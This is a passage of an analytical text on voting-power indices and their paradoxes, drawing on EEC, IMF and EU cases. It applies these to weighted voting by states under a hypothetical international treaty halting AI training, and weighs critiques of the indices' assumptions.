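Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the European Economic Community in 1973, and the members agreed on new weights for the Council. CVCE's *Evolution of qualified majority voting in the Council*, a table from an archive on European integration, gives the votes. France, Germany, Italy and Britain had 10 each, Belgium and the Netherlands 5, Denmark and Ireland 3, and Luxembourg 2:

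[41; 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2]

The enlargement reduced Luxembourg's share of the votes from 5.9% to 3.4% but increased its power. Luxembourg had previously been a null player in votes on Commission proposals. Now the four large states together had 40 votes, one short of the quota, as did any three of them with Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg could supply the missing vote in each case, so it was decisive in five of the 256 ways the others could vote, or 2%. France's Banzhaf measure fell from 31% to 21% and Belgium's from 19% to 11%.

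Brams and Affuso named this the paradox of new members in 1976. Luxembourg gained power largely because of how the votes happened to add up. With one vote instead of two, it would have been decisive in the same five cases. With two votes, it would have been decisive in 16 cases if the quota had been 40 instead of 41, and in 13 if the quota had been 42.

Greece's accession in 1981 is a cleaner example because no existing member's votes changed. Greece received 5 votes, and the quota rose to 45 out of 63. Luxembourg's measured power rose from 2% to 5.1%, the same as Denmark's, although Denmark had three votes to Luxembourg's two. But *Gaining Power through Enlargement* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2009) models the same enlargement as bargaining over a budget, and there Luxembourg's expected share falls from 6.3% to 4%, while the six largest existing members gain slightly.

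A halt treaty could produce the same paradox when a new party joins. Suppose a state with 10 votes enters the council of seven, and the quota stays at 80% of the total, which is now 88 of 110 votes. China's share of the votes falls from 15% to 13.6%, but its Banzhaf measure rises from 25% to 29.7%. The United States now needs 13 more votes to reach the quota, instead of 5. The five small states together have fewer than 13, so they can no longer replace China without the newcomer's help. Each small state's measure falls from 9.4% to 3.1%, so those that welcomed the new party for the sake of wider participation would lose two thirds of their influence.

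Rules that also count states can have this effect. If the six Western Balkan candidates joined the EU, a proposal would need 19 states instead of 15, while the EU's population would grow by only 3.9%. Kovács and colleagues found that the smallest members would then gain power and the largest would lose it. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia joined as well, every current member would have less power than today.

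### Laboratory tests

Real enlargements coincide with many other changes, so economists have tested the paradox in experiments. They used three voting bodies that Brams and Affuso had given as examples:

- [5; 3, 2, 2], where the member with three votes has a veto
- [4; 3, 2, 2], where any two members can win
- [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], which adds a fourth member with one vote

Two experiments at the University of Nottingham each had 160 participants. In each of ten rounds, participants were put in new groups of three or four, given new roles, and asked to divide 120 points. They received money for the points they won. In Montero, Sefton and Zhang's experiment (*Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, 2005), anyone could propose a division at any time, and the first proposal with enough votes took effect. In Drouvelis and colleagues' experiment, everyone submitted a proposal and the group voted on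 one that the computer picked at random. If it failed, they tried again, up to 20 times.

The table gives average points before and after enlargement, next to what each index predicts.

| Member and change of rule | Montero and colleagues | Drouvelis and colleagues | Shapley–Shubik index | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-vote member, from [5; 3, 2, 2] to [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] | 19.7 to 27.3 | 25.2 to 29.8 | 20 to 30 | 24 to 30 |
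| Three-vote member, from [4; 3, 2, 2] to [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] | 46.2 to 59.7 | 41.4 to 52.8 | 40 to 50 | 40 to 50 |

All four increases were statistically significant. The two-vote members' gain is easy to understand, since enlargement removed the other member's veto. The three-vote member's gain is more surprising because it never needs the newcomer's vote. Before enlargement, the two-vote members could win as a pair. Afterwards they also needed the newcomer, which made a deal with the three-vote member more attractive. In the structured experiment, the share of winning coalitions without surplus members that included the three-vote member rose from 63% to 85%.

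The indices predicted the direction of change better than its size. In the last four rounds of the free-form experiment, the three-vote member of the enlarged body averaged 69 points, well above the predicted 50. The participants were dividing a prize, so the results apply more directly to bargaining over exemptions than to a vote to repeal a halt.

### The paradox of redistribution

A member can also lose weight and gain power when the membership stays the same. Fischer and Schotter (1978) studied such cases in *The inevitability of the "paradox of redistribution"*. In one of their examples, three members have 55%, 35% and 10% of the votes, and a proposal needs more than 70%. The largest member can win only with the support of the second-largest. If the shares change to 50%, 25% and 25%, the largest member can win with either of the others, and its Banzhaf index rises from 1/2 to 3/5.

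In any body of six or more members, whatever the starting weights and quota, some redistribution will cut the weakest member's weight but raise its Banzhaf index. This is because the weakest of six members has an index of at most 1/6, while a member with a tiny weight can have an index of 1/5, as the last member does in [60; 59, 40, 1]. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the paradox is always possible with seven or more members. Under a simple majority, it is always possible with four or more members on either index.

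The redistributions in this proof are extreme, so Fischer and Schotter also simulated random ones. The paradox appeared in up to 30% of cases with six members. The simulation drew the old and new weights independently, so its changes were still much larger than most real revisions. The reverse paradox, in which a member gains weight and loses power, is equally likely under these random changes. The reverse paradox cannot happen if every member starts with a veto.

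Both paradoxes can occur together in the council of seven. Suppose that the small states build data centres while China falls behind, and the weights at a quota of 80 become

[80; 74, 11, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3]

The United States has lost a vote, but it is now decisive in 58 of 64 cases instead of 48, because two small states can supply the votes it lacks, where it used to need three. Each small state has gained a vote but is decisive in 4 cases instead of 6, because the extra votes make each of them easier to replace.

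The best-known real case comes from the IMF. As Petróczy recounts, Jacob Dreyer and Andrew Schotter (1980) found that an amendment to the Fund's founding agreement lowered the voting weights of 38 countries but raised their Banzhaf indices. Fischer and Schotter note that the changes in weight were not drastic and that the results ran counter to the planners' intent. However, a higher index does not prove that these countries were decisive more often.

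### Blocs

A bloc is a group of members that settle on a common position and then cast all their votes together. A member of a bloc is decisive if its vote decides the bloc's position and the bloc's votes decide the result. The member's Banzhaf measure is therefore the product of the probabilities of these two events, as for Penrose's citizens.

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* applies this idea to Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, the Benelux countries, which already had a customs union. Suppose that they decided by majority among themselves and then cast their five votes together. Under the 12-vote rule, the Council becomes

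[12; 5, 4, 4, 4]

Any three of the four players can now pass a proposal. The bloc is decisive when exactly two of the three large states vote yes, which happens in 3 of 8 cases. Luxembourg decides the bloc's position when Belgium and the Netherlands disagree, which is half the time. Luxembourg's measure is therefore 3/8 × 1/2, or 18.75%, up from zero.

Belgium and the Netherlands also have a measure of 18.75%, the same as without the bloc, and France's rises from 31.25% to 37.5%. On the Shapley–Shubik index, Luxembourg's gain comes entirely from its partners. Luxembourg rises from zero to 10%, Belgium and the Netherlands each fall from 15% to 10%, and the large states' scores do not change. Mayer infers a common Benelux vote from the three countries' close ties, not from any record of one. Still, the result shows that a null player can become decisive without any change in the treaty.

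A bloc would have a larger effect in the council of seven at a quota of 85, where the United States needs either China or all five small states. If the small states form a bloc and decide by internal majority, the United States can get all 10 of their votes by winning the support of three of them.

| Small states vote | US decisive | China decisive | Each small state decisive | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
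| Separately | 33/64 | 31/64 | 1/64 | 25.8% |
| As a bloc | 48/64 | 16/64 | 6/64 | 37.5% |

Each small state is decisive six times as often, and China's measure falls from 31/64 to 1/4. The United States also gains, because it now has two realistic partners. But the bloc makes the halt easier to lift. When the small states voted separately, any one of them could force the United States to seek China's support. Within the bloc, two cautious governments can lose the internal vote, and their votes then count toward lifting the halt.

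Whether a bloc benefits its members depends on the quota and on the bloc's internal rule. At a quota of 80, the bloc leaves each small state's measure at 6/64, because the United States already needed three of them. If the bloc votes yes only when all five agree, the measure falls to 1/64. At quotas from 86 to 90, the bloc is useless because even 10 votes are too few to replace China.

Joining a bloc can also reduce the power of a member that would be strong alone. If China joined the five small states at a quota of 85, and the bloc needed four of its six members to vote yes, China's measure would fall from 31/64 to 10/64, because China would have only one of the six votes that decide the bloc's position.

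### Splitting and merging holdings

On the Banzhaf measure, a state neither gains nor loses total power by dividing its chips between two members, and two states' joint power stays the same if they combine their holdings into one member. If two members switch from no to yes one after the other while everyone else's vote stays the same, and the two switches together change the result, then exactly one of the switches changes it. Averaging over both orders gives each member's own measure, so the measure of a merged member is the sum of the two.

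The indices can still change because the other members' power changes. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which one of three members with two votes each splits into two members with one vote each.

| Quota | Index of the member before splitting | Combined Banzhaf index after | Combined Shapley–Shubik index after |
|---|---|---|---|
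| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Splitting in two can at most double a member's index, but the possible loss grows with the number of members. Merging can also raise or lower power. From the figures Kovács and colleagues give for today's EU, France and Germany's Banzhaf indices add up to 22.3%. If the two always voted together, their joint index would fall to 18.4%, because other members would be decisive more often. On the Shapley–Shubik index, however, their combined power would rise from 31.7% to 41.1%.

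These effects matter mainly when members share a prize according to an index. In a vote on lifting the halt, a state that has split its votes in two casts as many as before if it controls both parts, and fewer if it doesn't.

Splitting is a danger where the treaty treats large and small holdings differently. Under a 40% cap, for example, the United States could move the excess 35 percentage points of computing power to a state that always votes with it. Together they would have 75% of the votes, and the cap would have no effect. Also requiring a majority of states creates a similar incentive to bring dependent states into the treaty. Counting jointly controlled holdings as one would help, but inspectors would then have to establish who controls a data centre, which is often harder than locating it.

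### Fixed, periodic and automatic revision

Fixed weights are the simplest to administer and have a long precedent. CVCE's table shows that France, Germany and Italy kept 10 votes each in the Council from 1973 until 2004, even though reunification greatly increased Germany's population in 1990.

Compute weights would become outdated much sooner. If capacity kept growing at its recent rate, the chips that existed at signing would make up 30% of the world's stock after one year and 9% after two. A halt would probably slow this growth, but a state whose share had risen sharply might still rather withdraw than accept its old weight.

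Periodic revision lets the parties negotiate over a change before it takes effect, but the IMF's experience suggests that this can be slow. Its latest review of subscriptions ended in December 2023 and took effect only at the end of 2024. Petróczy notes that members' weights still differ substantially from those the Fund's economic formula would give. States would also have a reason to buy chips just before each count. If a revision needs a large majority, the members that would lose power may be able to block it.

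Automatic revision avoids that obstacle. The Council of the European Union has used population shares since 2014, which works well because populations change slowly and governments count them fairly reliably. Computing power changes quickly, and governments don't count it as reliably. Under an automatic formula, the United States could become a dictator through a routine update of the figures, without a vote by the other parties.

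An Intelsat-style quota, set at the largest member's votes plus a fixed amount, would prevent this but still shift power among the other members. Suppose the rule is "US votes plus 5" and the shares move from 75, 15 and 2 each to 80, 15 and 1 each. The quota rises from 80 to 85, so the United States still needs 5 votes from others. China can still supply them alone, but without China it now takes all five small states instead of three. China's measure rises from 16/64 to 31/64, and each small state's falls from 6/64 to 1/64.

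Fixed weights seem safest for a halt of a few years. A longer halt would need scheduled revisions. New weights would take effect only after the parties had seen how often each member would be decisive and which members would gain or lose a veto. The parties could then adjust the quota in the same decision as the weights.

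## Whether the indices measure real power

A power index starts from a count of the ways in which members could vote. Four premises lead from this count to a claim about real power:

- members vote independently of each other
- each member is as likely to vote yes as no
- power consists in being decisive
- members make the decision in the formal vote

Critics have disputed all four premises, some of them with data. If the premises don't hold for a vote on lifting a halt, a government that relies on an index could join a treaty that protects it much less than it expects, or reject one that would protect it well.

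### Results that need no coin tosses

Part of the analysis holds under any assumption about how members vote. Leech (2003) defended the field on this ground in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*. Luxembourg's lack of power in 1958 follows from arithmetic, and he found two similar cases in the IMF. Many IMF members belong to groups that each elect one director to the Executive Board, and the director casts the whole group's votes together. In one group, Spain had 30,739 votes, Venezuela 26,841 and Mexico 26,108, while five Central American countries had 9,301 between them.

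If this group decides by simple majority, a decision needs 46,495 votes. Any two of the three large members have more than that, but Spain and all five small members together have 40,040. The five are therefore null players. Estonia, which had 902 of the 76,276 votes in the Nordic and Baltic group, is also a null player.

Several findings about a halt don't depend on assumptions about how members vote. For example, a state with 72% of the votes is a dictator at a two-thirds quota, whatever governments believe about AI. This result assumes that governments respect the vote, but not that they vote at random. Measuring the power of a member that has some but not all of it does require assumptions about how members vote.

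### Independent votes

States deciding whether to lift a halt would read the same test results and hear from many of the same experts, so their votes would tend to be correlated.

Suppose five states have one vote each. The evidence on safety is equally likely to favour lifting the halt or keeping it, and each state independently votes with the evidence 90% of the time. Overall, each state is as likely to vote yes as no. If lifting the halt takes three votes, a state is decisive when the other four split evenly. The probability of that split is 6/16, or 37.5%, if the states vote by coin toss, but 6 × 0.9² × 0.1², or 4.9%, if they vote on the shared evidence.

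| Votes needed to lift the halt | Each state decisive: coin tosses | Each state decisive: shared evidence | Halt ends: coin tosses | Halt ends: shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 37.5% | 4.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | 25% | 14.8% | 18.8% | 46.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 6.3% | 32.8% | 3.1% | 29.5% |

When votes are correlated, the other four states agree more often, so a state is decisive less often under a simple majority but about five times as often under unanimity. A high quota is also much easier to reach. The IMF's tiny power to act at an 85% quota, which is calculated as if members voted by coin toss, is therefore a poor guide to how often governments would reach that quota if the same evidence influenced all of them.

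Defenders of the indices reply that a voting rule should not depend on current alliances. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, point out that Britain and Spain may be far apart on fishing but close on another issue, and that governments and their alliances keep changing. Leech adds that a designer who tried to allow for alliances might give France fewer votes because it tends to side with Germany, and Britain more because it tends not to side with anyone. The designer would then have no principle for deciding how many votes a new member should get.

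Some evidence from the EU supports this reply. In *Power, Connected Coalitions, and Efficiency*, Hosli examined the Council votes published for December 1993 to December 1994. She found little sign of regular alliances, though Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands seemed to coordinate fairly often. Pajala and Widgrén (2004) built three variants of the Banzhaf index that use empirical information, and found that the variants' averages converged towards the ordinary index. They concluded that no single ordering of the members or the issues dominates.

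This is a good reply for a body that decides on many subjects, as the EU does. But the parties to a halt would vote repeatedly on the same subject, so their disagreements would have less chance to average out. The reply is also mainly about alliances, and a designer who declines to guess at those can still expect evidence of danger to move most governments in the same direction.

Leech also defends the indices by arguing that each member has the right to vote as it chooses, so one can count every possible outcome once without assuming anything about behaviour. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, answer that counting all voters equally is not the same as counting all combinations of votes equally. The five states above show that they are right, because the model treats the states identically but makes some combinations of votes much more likely than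 others.

Correlation can also change members' relative power. In the council of seven, the United States has 75 votes, China has 15 and five small states have 2 each. The next table gives the results of the same shared-evidence model for this council at a quota of 80.

| Member | Decisive: coin tosses | Decisive: shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 55.3% |
| China | 25% | 5.3% |
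| Each small state | 9.4% | 0.4% |

The United States is decisive three times as often as China when members vote by coin toss, and ten times as often when they vote on shared evidence. When the evidence favours lifting, the small states can nearly always supply the votes that the United States needs, so China can seldom stop it. More than nine tenths of the cases in which China is still decisive arise when the evidence is against lifting and the United States votes to lift anyway. These cases are rare, but they are when the other parties would most want somebody to be able to stop the United States. An index that counts how often a member is decisive does not measure how much depends on the member's vote in such cases.

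A different response is to build members' preferences into the index. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) doubted that this works, arguing that the indices either ignore what members want or include it in ways that produce unstable and misleading results.

As Petróczy recounts, Fuad Aleskerov and colleagues included countries' preferences about coalition partners in a 2008 study of power in the IMF. They assumed that countries are more willing to form coalitions with neighbours and with partners in political and economic integration. They multiplied a country's influence within its group by the group's influence on the Executive Board. The results held when they varied the weight of these preferences. In 2010 they estimated countries' willingness to cooperate from the trade between them. In that study, preferences mattered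 more as the quota rose from a simple majority to 70% and 85%, especially for smaller countries.

In the 2008 study, the group led by the Netherlands scored higher than the United States at an 85% quota, which is hard to accept as a measure of power because only the United States can block a proposal alone. An index of this kind seems to measure how easily a member finds partners as much as what it can do with its votes. In a vote on lifting an AI halt, trade would also be a weak substitute for governments' views on whether AI training is safe.

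### Predictable votes

Some states' votes would be fairly predictable even without shared evidence. States at the frontier of AI, for example, would lean towards lifting the halt. A member's leaning does not change how often its own vote is decisive, because that depends only on how the others vote, but it can greatly change how often the other members' votes are decisive.

In the council of seven at a quota of 80, nothing passes without the United States. If the United States votes to lift 90% of the time and the others vote by coin toss, China is decisive in 45% of cases and each small state in 17%. If the United States votes to lift only 10% of the time, these figures fall to 5% and 2%. The United States is decisive 75% of the time in both cases.

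As with the square-root rule, defenders of even odds appeal to the designer's ignorance of future votes. Albert (2003), in *The Voting Power Approach*, rejected this, arguing that one could just as well treat every number of yes votes as equally likely, as the Shapley–Shubik index does, and that the choice is a matter of taste. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, also objected to treating all states of the world as equally likely, since the results then depend on how one divides them up.

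In *The voting power approach* (2003), Felsenthal and Machover reply to Albert with an example of 20 voters. There is only one way for all 20 to vote yes, but there are 184,756 ways for exactly ten to vote yes. They think it would be irrational to bet on both events at the same odds.

This reply is less convincing than it looks, because the coin-toss model assumes that one member's vote tells us nothing about another's, and a designer who is ignorant of the members' views has no grounds for assuming that. If all divisions are equally likely, then even after we learn that 19 of the 20 members voted yes, the chance that the last one did too is still 50%. Someone who knew nothing about the members would surely take the 19 votes as a hint. If instead every number of yes votes is equally likely, the chance for the last member rises to 20/21.

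### Coin tosses and real elections

Gelman and colleagues tested the coin-toss model on election results. If citizens voted at random, the winner's margin, as a share of the votes, would shrink with the square root of the number of voters. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in the 2000 presidential election, so under this model its margins would typically be about a sixth as large.

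Gelman, Katz and Bafumi plotted the margin in each US state against the number of voters, n, for the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, and fitted a curve proportional to n^α. If people voted at random, α would be −0.5. If margins didn't depend on the number of voters, it would be 0. The best fit was −0.16. On that estimate, the margin in a state with 38 times as many voters is a little over half as large, whereas random voting implies that it would be about a sixth as large.

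Other elections gave similar results. The data covered elections to US state legislatures (1984–90), the US House of Representatives (1896–1992) and the US Senate (1988–96), as well as European national elections (1950–98), but excluded contests in which the loser got less than 10% of the vote. In every data set, α was closer to 0 than to −0.5.

A simulation showed that real states depart from the random-voting model because opinion swings together across a state, a region or the whole country. It used presidential votes by congressional district, removed the national swing from each election, and assigned the districts at random to imaginary states. The best fit was then −0.494, almost exactly what random voting predicts.

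Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should ignore passing political patterns, and note that nobody wants to give Utah and Massachusetts extra votes because their voters are far from the national centre. But they ask that an assumption made in advance be right on average, which seems reasonable.

Their data cover citizens choosing a winner within a state, not governments voting in a council. For the later stage, their analysis treats a state's chance of being decisive as roughly proportional to its votes. The evidence therefore counts directly against the square-root rule, which depends on citizens voting independently, but only indirectly against the Banzhaf measure of a government's power. It still matters for that measure because governments' votes can be correlated too.

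### Measurement, prediction and design

Albert objected more generally that the indices are measurement without theory. His critics quote him as saying that voting power theory has no implications that facts could refute, and that political scientists can safely ignore it.

Felsenthal and Machover argue that voting power theory does make predictions. In 2001 they calculated that the voting rule in the EU's Treaty of Nice would greatly reduce a 27-member Council's power to act. They predicted that the Council would tend to get stuck unless the members lowered the quota considerably. The example doesn't help them much, because the Council kept passing laws under that rule until a new one replaced it in 2014.

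Their better argument is that the theory's main purpose is to help people design voting rules. When the EU's governments gave France and Italy equal weights, they were equalizing the part of each country's power that comes from the rule. They were not trying to equalize the two countries' influence in practice, which they could not have done.

List (2003), in another reply, *The voting power approach*, agrees with Albert that the indices are not a theory of how the world behaves. He calls them a theory of measurement, which can supplement theories that explain behaviour or set standards of fairness. Leech similarly separates indices for judging constitutions from indices for studying actual behaviour, and thinks the latter need much more research.

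List's position seems the most defensible. Negotiators can use the indices to compare two drafts of a halt treaty, or to discover that a clause has left a party with no influence. But they would need a theory of governments' preferences to estimate how likely a halt is to end within five years.

### Decisiveness and success

A government presumably cares more about getting the result it wants than about being decisive. If votes are independent and evenly divided, states that are decisive more often also get their way more often, as in the count for the Council of 1958, but this no longer holds when votes are correlated. In the five-state example with a quota of three, when all states toss coins, a state is decisive in 37.5% of cases and successful in 69%. When the states share evidence, it is decisive in 4.9% and successful in 90%.

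Defenders of the Banzhaf measure answer that success includes luck, as it did for Luxembourg. Even defining power as the ability to change outcomes can go wrong here. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) defines a voter's power as the probability that the proposal passes if the voter says yes, minus the probability that it passes if the voter says no. If votes are independent, this equals the probability that the voter is decisive.

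When votes are correlated, the formula can give power to a null player, a voter whose vote never affects the result. Suppose the United States has 75% of the votes under a simple majority, so China is a null player, but each country votes with the evidence 90% of the time. The halt then ends 82% of the time when China votes yes and 18% of the time when it votes no. The formula gives China a power of 64%, the difference between these figures, only because China tends to agree with the United States.

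Another way to measure success is by distance. Bernard Steunenberg and colleagues proposed comparing how far the result is, on average, from a member's favourite outcome with how far it is from a null player's. Felsenthal and Machover showed how this relates to the Banzhaf measure, which the formulas below call β. A member votes for whichever is nearer to its favourite outcome, the proposal or the status quo. Let r be the average distance to the nearer of the two and R the average distance to the farther. By the earlier relation between power and success, the member gets the nearer one with probability (1 + β)/2, so its average distance from the result is

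(1 − β)/2 × R + (1 + β)/2 × r

For a null player, β is 0 and the average distance is (R + r)/2. The member's advantage, as a share of the null player's distance, is therefore

β × (R − r)/(R + r)

The fraction is the same for every member, so the distance measure ranks members in the same order as the Banzhaf measure. The proof requires that all outcomes be equally likely and that none have a special position, as with points on a circle. A vote to repeal or keep a halt has only two outcomes and can meet these conditions. A scale of training limits has a bottom and a top, so a member that prefers a limit near the middle may often get a result close to it without having much influence.

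Researchers have also tested whether members with a higher index do better in practice. In 2002 Leech calculated both indices for shareholders in British companies, where one large shareholder often faces many small ones. According to Petróczy, Leech found that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the large shareholder's actual influence, giving it much less power than the Banzhaf index does. But small shareholders rarely coordinate, so their votes may cancel out in a way that governments' votes would not.

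In *What Determines EU Decision Making?* (2004), Heikki Kauppi and Mika Widgrén compared EU members' shares of the Union's budget with their voting power and with their needs, such as those of large farming sectors or poor regions. They reported that voting power could account for at least 60% of spending, and for as much as 90% when their index allowed for cooperation between members. This is good evidence that votes bring material benefits. But like the laboratory tests of enlargement, it concerns how a prize is divided, so it is more relevant to exemptions than to repeal.

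*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in supervised online chat rooms. The design deliberately removed most political influences other than vote trading. Two standard indices reflected participants' power, while other indices and simple vote shares did not. Because those influences were absent, the result is not evidence against the objection that real votes are correlated.

### Getting the answer right

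Whether it is safe to resume training is partly a question of fact, so a majority can get what it wants and still be wrong. If the aim is accuracy, votes should follow reliability. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush considered members who judge independently, each with a known probability p of being right. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and both mistakes are equally bad, the best weight for each member is

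log [p / (1 − p)]

Suppose one state is right 90% of the time and two others 70% of the time. With natural logarithms, their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The first state outweighs the others combined, so it should decide alone, which gives the right decision 90% of the time, compared with 87% under a simple majority of the three. The most accurate rule can therefore make most members null players.

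Lifting a halt by mistake is probably worse than delaying needlessly. If it does a hundred times the harm, as assumed earlier, the odds that lifting is safe should be better than 100 to 1. In the example, a unanimous yes vote from the three states gives odds of only 9 × 7/3 × 7/3, or 49 to 1, which would not justify lifting the halt.

Neither computing power nor great-power status measures reliability directly. A state with many chips probably has more people who understand frontier models, but it also has more to gain from believing they are safe. Great-power status has even less to do with the ability to judge AI systems. A treaty could weight states by their track record, but there would be few earlier decisions to score, and a state whose warnings had kept the halt in place could never prove it had been right.

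Shared evidence limits accuracy as well. If the evidence points to the right decision 80% of the time and each state votes with it 90% of the time, a majority of five states is right slightly less than 80% of the time. Adding 185 states would not raise this above 80%, because more voters can correct each other's mistakes but not a mistake in the report they all read. Separate safety tests by several institutes would probably improve the decision more than any change in the weights.

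### Decisions outside the vote

Garrett and Tsebelis's other main objection is that the indices cannot capture the EU's procedures, in particular who controls the agenda. Felsenthal and Machover reply that one can combine simple voting rules into a composite rule that covers the Commission, the Council and the European Parliament together. *Elephant in the Room* goes some way towards this with a model of Council voting that includes the Commission's role and drops the assumption that all coalitions are equally likely.

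The model of the draft treaty treats the Director-General as a sixteenth member alongside the fifteen seats. It is also a composite rule, but it leaves out the power to choose which training limit to propose. The reply therefore works for a vote on repeal, where there is little choice about what to propose, but Garrett and Tsebelis seem right about votes on the training limit.

Governments also do much of their bargaining before they vote. Hosli notes that the EU's Council did not often hold formal votes, although the possibility of a majority vote changed how its members negotiated. In the records she studied, usually only a few governments opposed a proposal, and significantly fewer voted against proposals once they knew the results would be public. A government that expects to lose may vote yes, so recorded votes are an unreliable test of any index.

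A state can also leave the treaty or defy the result. In the fifteen-seat council, eight votes lift the halt, so if every member votes by coin toss, the council lifts it half the time. If the United States and China would each resume training whenever they voted to lift the halt and lost, the halt would survive only when both voted to keep it and at least six of the other 13 members did the same, which happens 17.7% of the time. The written rule gives each of the two countries a power to initiate of 20.9%, but in practice either could always end the halt.

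In practice, defying the halt brings penalties such as sanctions, which a state will accept only if it wants to resume badly enough. The chance that the halt ends would therefore be between 50% and 82.3%, depending on how strictly the halt was enforced.

Felsenthal and Machover treat the power that comes from the rule as a benchmark, and a state's actual circumstances then add to that power or subtract from it. That is a fair description of what an index can do, but exit and defiance help the side that wants to lift a halt more than the side that wants to keep it. A state with enough chips to train alone can get much of what it wants by leaving, whereas a state that wants the halt to continue gains nothing by leaving, because its own restraint does not protect it from systems trained elsewhere.

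The threat to leave can also affect the vote. The other parties might agree to a higher training limit just to keep a leading state in the treaty. If they did so by a large majority, that state's own vote would not be decisive, even though its threat had produced the result.
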